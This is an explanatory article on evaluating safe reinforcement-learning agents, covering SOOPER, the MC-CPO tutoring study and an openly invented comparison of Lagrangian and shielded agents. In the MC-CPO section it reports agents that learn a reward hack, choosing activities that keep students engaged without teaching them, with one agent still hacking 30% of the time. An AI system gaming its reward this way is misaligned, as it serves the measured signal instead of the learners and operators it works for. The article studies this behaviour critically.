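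SOOPER was also used to train a real remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five training runs, the average cost stayed within the limit, and the car ended with about twice the cautious policy's reward. This is a rare experiment on real hardware in which both the training record and the final result were safe. It supports the claim that SOOPER can improve this car's driving without exceeding the limit on average. It doesn't show that every episode stayed within the limit, because the guarantee is about expected cost and the plot shows an average over runs.

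In a further experiment, the cautious policy was learned from 2 million recorded steps of Safety Gym's easier goal task for the Point robot. SOOPER stayed within the limit during the online phase, but that result excludes the cost incurred while recording those steps, which might be the larger part of the total on a real robot. Wendl and colleagues list learning without resets as an open problem, so the guarantee doesn't yet extend to a system that runs continuously after release.

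### A filter that arrives after training

A designer can also train an agent without regard for safety and add a filter afterward. In *MC-CPO*, Olukola and Rahimi (2026) tested this for tutoring software, where an agent picks a student's next activity and earns reward for engagement. This reward could lead the agent to keep the student busy without teaching anything.

In the smallest test of MC-CPO, the agent makes one choice. A "hack" earns 1 and violates the constraint, while a real lesson earns 0.6 and doesn't. The unconstrained agent learned to choose the hack 99.9% of the time. A second agent had exactly the same training, because its filter was applied only at evaluation. It violated the constraint in nearly every one of its 20,000 training episodes, but never at test, where its return was 0.0005. MC-CPO, which learns under the constraint, chose the lesson and earned 0.600, after some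 early violations.

The clean test is not evidence that the policy is safe, since it was the filter that blocked the hack. But the near-zero return may be due more to this filter's design than to filtering in general. The agent picked the lesson, which earns 0.6, about once in 1,000 tries. That gives an average return of about 0.0006, close to the reported figure, so the filter seems to have cancelled the hack without substituting another action. A mask that removed the hack and rescaled the remaining probabilities would have left only the lesson, and the same policy would have earned 0.6.

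Olukola and Rahimi also prove that, for some problems, filtering after training always does worse. As written, their condition on the filter lets it choose any permitted action, including the best one, so the proof seems to need a stricter condition.

A longer test had five lessons in sequence and five choices per episode. Here the filtered agent earned 2.94 and MC-CPO 3.54, which looks like another win for MC-CPO. But lessons earn 0.6 each, and five of them, with the discount, come to exactly 2.94. Nobody can earn more without hacking. MC-CPO still chose the hack 30% of the time, and

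$$4.90\times(0.304\times 1+0.696\times 0.6)\approx 3.54,$$

where 4.90 is the discounted number of choices. The hacks therefore account for all of its extra return. MC-CPO did have fewer steps on which the student was engaged without learning, 2.6 per episode against 3.6, so it was the better teacher. The filtered agent obeyed the ban on hacking, but it apparently spent most of its time on permitted lessons that taught nothing new.

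### A worked comparison

The following numbers are invented. An evaluator trains a Lagrangian agent and a shielded agent for 2,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each, with a budget of 25 and a cost of 1 per unsafe step. Each finished policy then runs for 300 test episodes, and the shielded agent's policy runs for another 300 without its shield.

| Measure | Lagrangian agent | Shielded agent | Same policy, shield off |
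|---|---|---|---|
| Cost rate in training | 0.04 | 0.0003 | n/a |
| Mean test cost | 18 | 0 | 31 |
| Violation-free test episodes | 40% | 100% | 35% |
| Test return | 24 | 19 | 22 |
| Steps with an intervention | n/a | 6% | n/a |

Over 2 million training steps, the Lagrangian agent had 80,000 unsafe steps and the shielded agent had 600. Judged by mean cost, the Lagrangian agent was unsafe in training, where it averaged 40 per episode, but is safe at test. The shielded agent averaged 0.3 per training episode and is safe at test only with the shield.

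Neither system ranks above the other under the Safety Gym rule, because both complete systems meet the budget, but the Lagrangian agent has the higher return and the shielded agent has the lower cost rate. The choice between them has to depend on what the user needs.

Suppose a user trains in a simulator and can't run a shield on the device. Each unsafe step on the device causes a little wear, and the budget of 25 is the real limit. The 80,000 unsafe training steps don't matter to this user because they happen in simulation. The user can choose either the Lagrangian policy or the other policy without its shield. Only the Lagrangian policy is within budget, and it also gets more reward, 24 against 22.

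Before accepting the policy, the user should check how much the cost varies between episodes. The mean of 18 is 7 below the budget of 25, and with 300 episodes its 95% confidence interval stays below the budget if the standard deviation is under about 60. The 60% of episodes with a violation have an average cost of 30, so some episodes exceed the budget. If that is a problem, the user should test the cost of individual episodes instead of the mean.

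The two policies violate the constraint about equally often, in 40% and 35% of episodes, and with 300 episodes each, that difference could easily be chance. The unshielded policy's violations last longer, averaging 48 unsafe steps in the episodes that have any.

**A user who trains on the robot itself.** If the budget of 25 also applies in training, the Lagrangian agent fails with its average of 40, and the shielded agent wins. Suppose instead that the user can put a price on damage, and each unsafe step does as much harm as $k$ units of return are worth. In use, the Lagrangian agent is then worth $24-18k$ per episode and the shielded agent 19. The Lagrangian agent is ahead only if $k$ is below about 0.28, and it first has to make up for 79,400 extra unsafe steps in training. That takes

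$$N=\frac{79{,}400\,k}{5-18k}$$

episodes of use, leaving out whatever the agents earned while learning. At $k=0.1$ it takes about 2,500 episodes, and at $k=0.2$ about 11,300. So the shielded agent is the better choice unless damage is cheap and the robot will work for a long time without retraining. Any violations from building the shield or tuning either agent on the same robot belong in the calculation too, and could change the answer.

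If a robot works near people and its user accepts no violations, the only suitable choice is the shielded agent with its shield always on. The Lagrangian agent has violations in 60% of its test episodes, and the shielded agent would have them in most episodes without its shield. The user therefore also needs a way to stop the robot if the shield fails. With this agent, the user has to accept a return of 19.

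Even this agent hasn't passed yet. Its 300 test episodes without a violation only put the violation rate below 1%, and a requirement of 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 such episodes. The training log also shows that the shield let 600 unsafe steps through. If they all came early, while the shield was still learning its model, they are weak evidence about the finished system. If they were instead spread over the whole of training in runs of 20 steps, they would have affected 30 episodes, or 1.5%. A system that still failed that often would have only a 1% chance of completing 300 test episodes without a violation, so the test result makes this second explanation unlikely.

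But the 600 steps could also have come from three episodes with 200 unsafe steps each. A system that fails in 3 of 2,000 episodes has a 64% chance of a clean test. This user should find those episodes in the log and replay their starting conditions with the finished system before using the robot near people.
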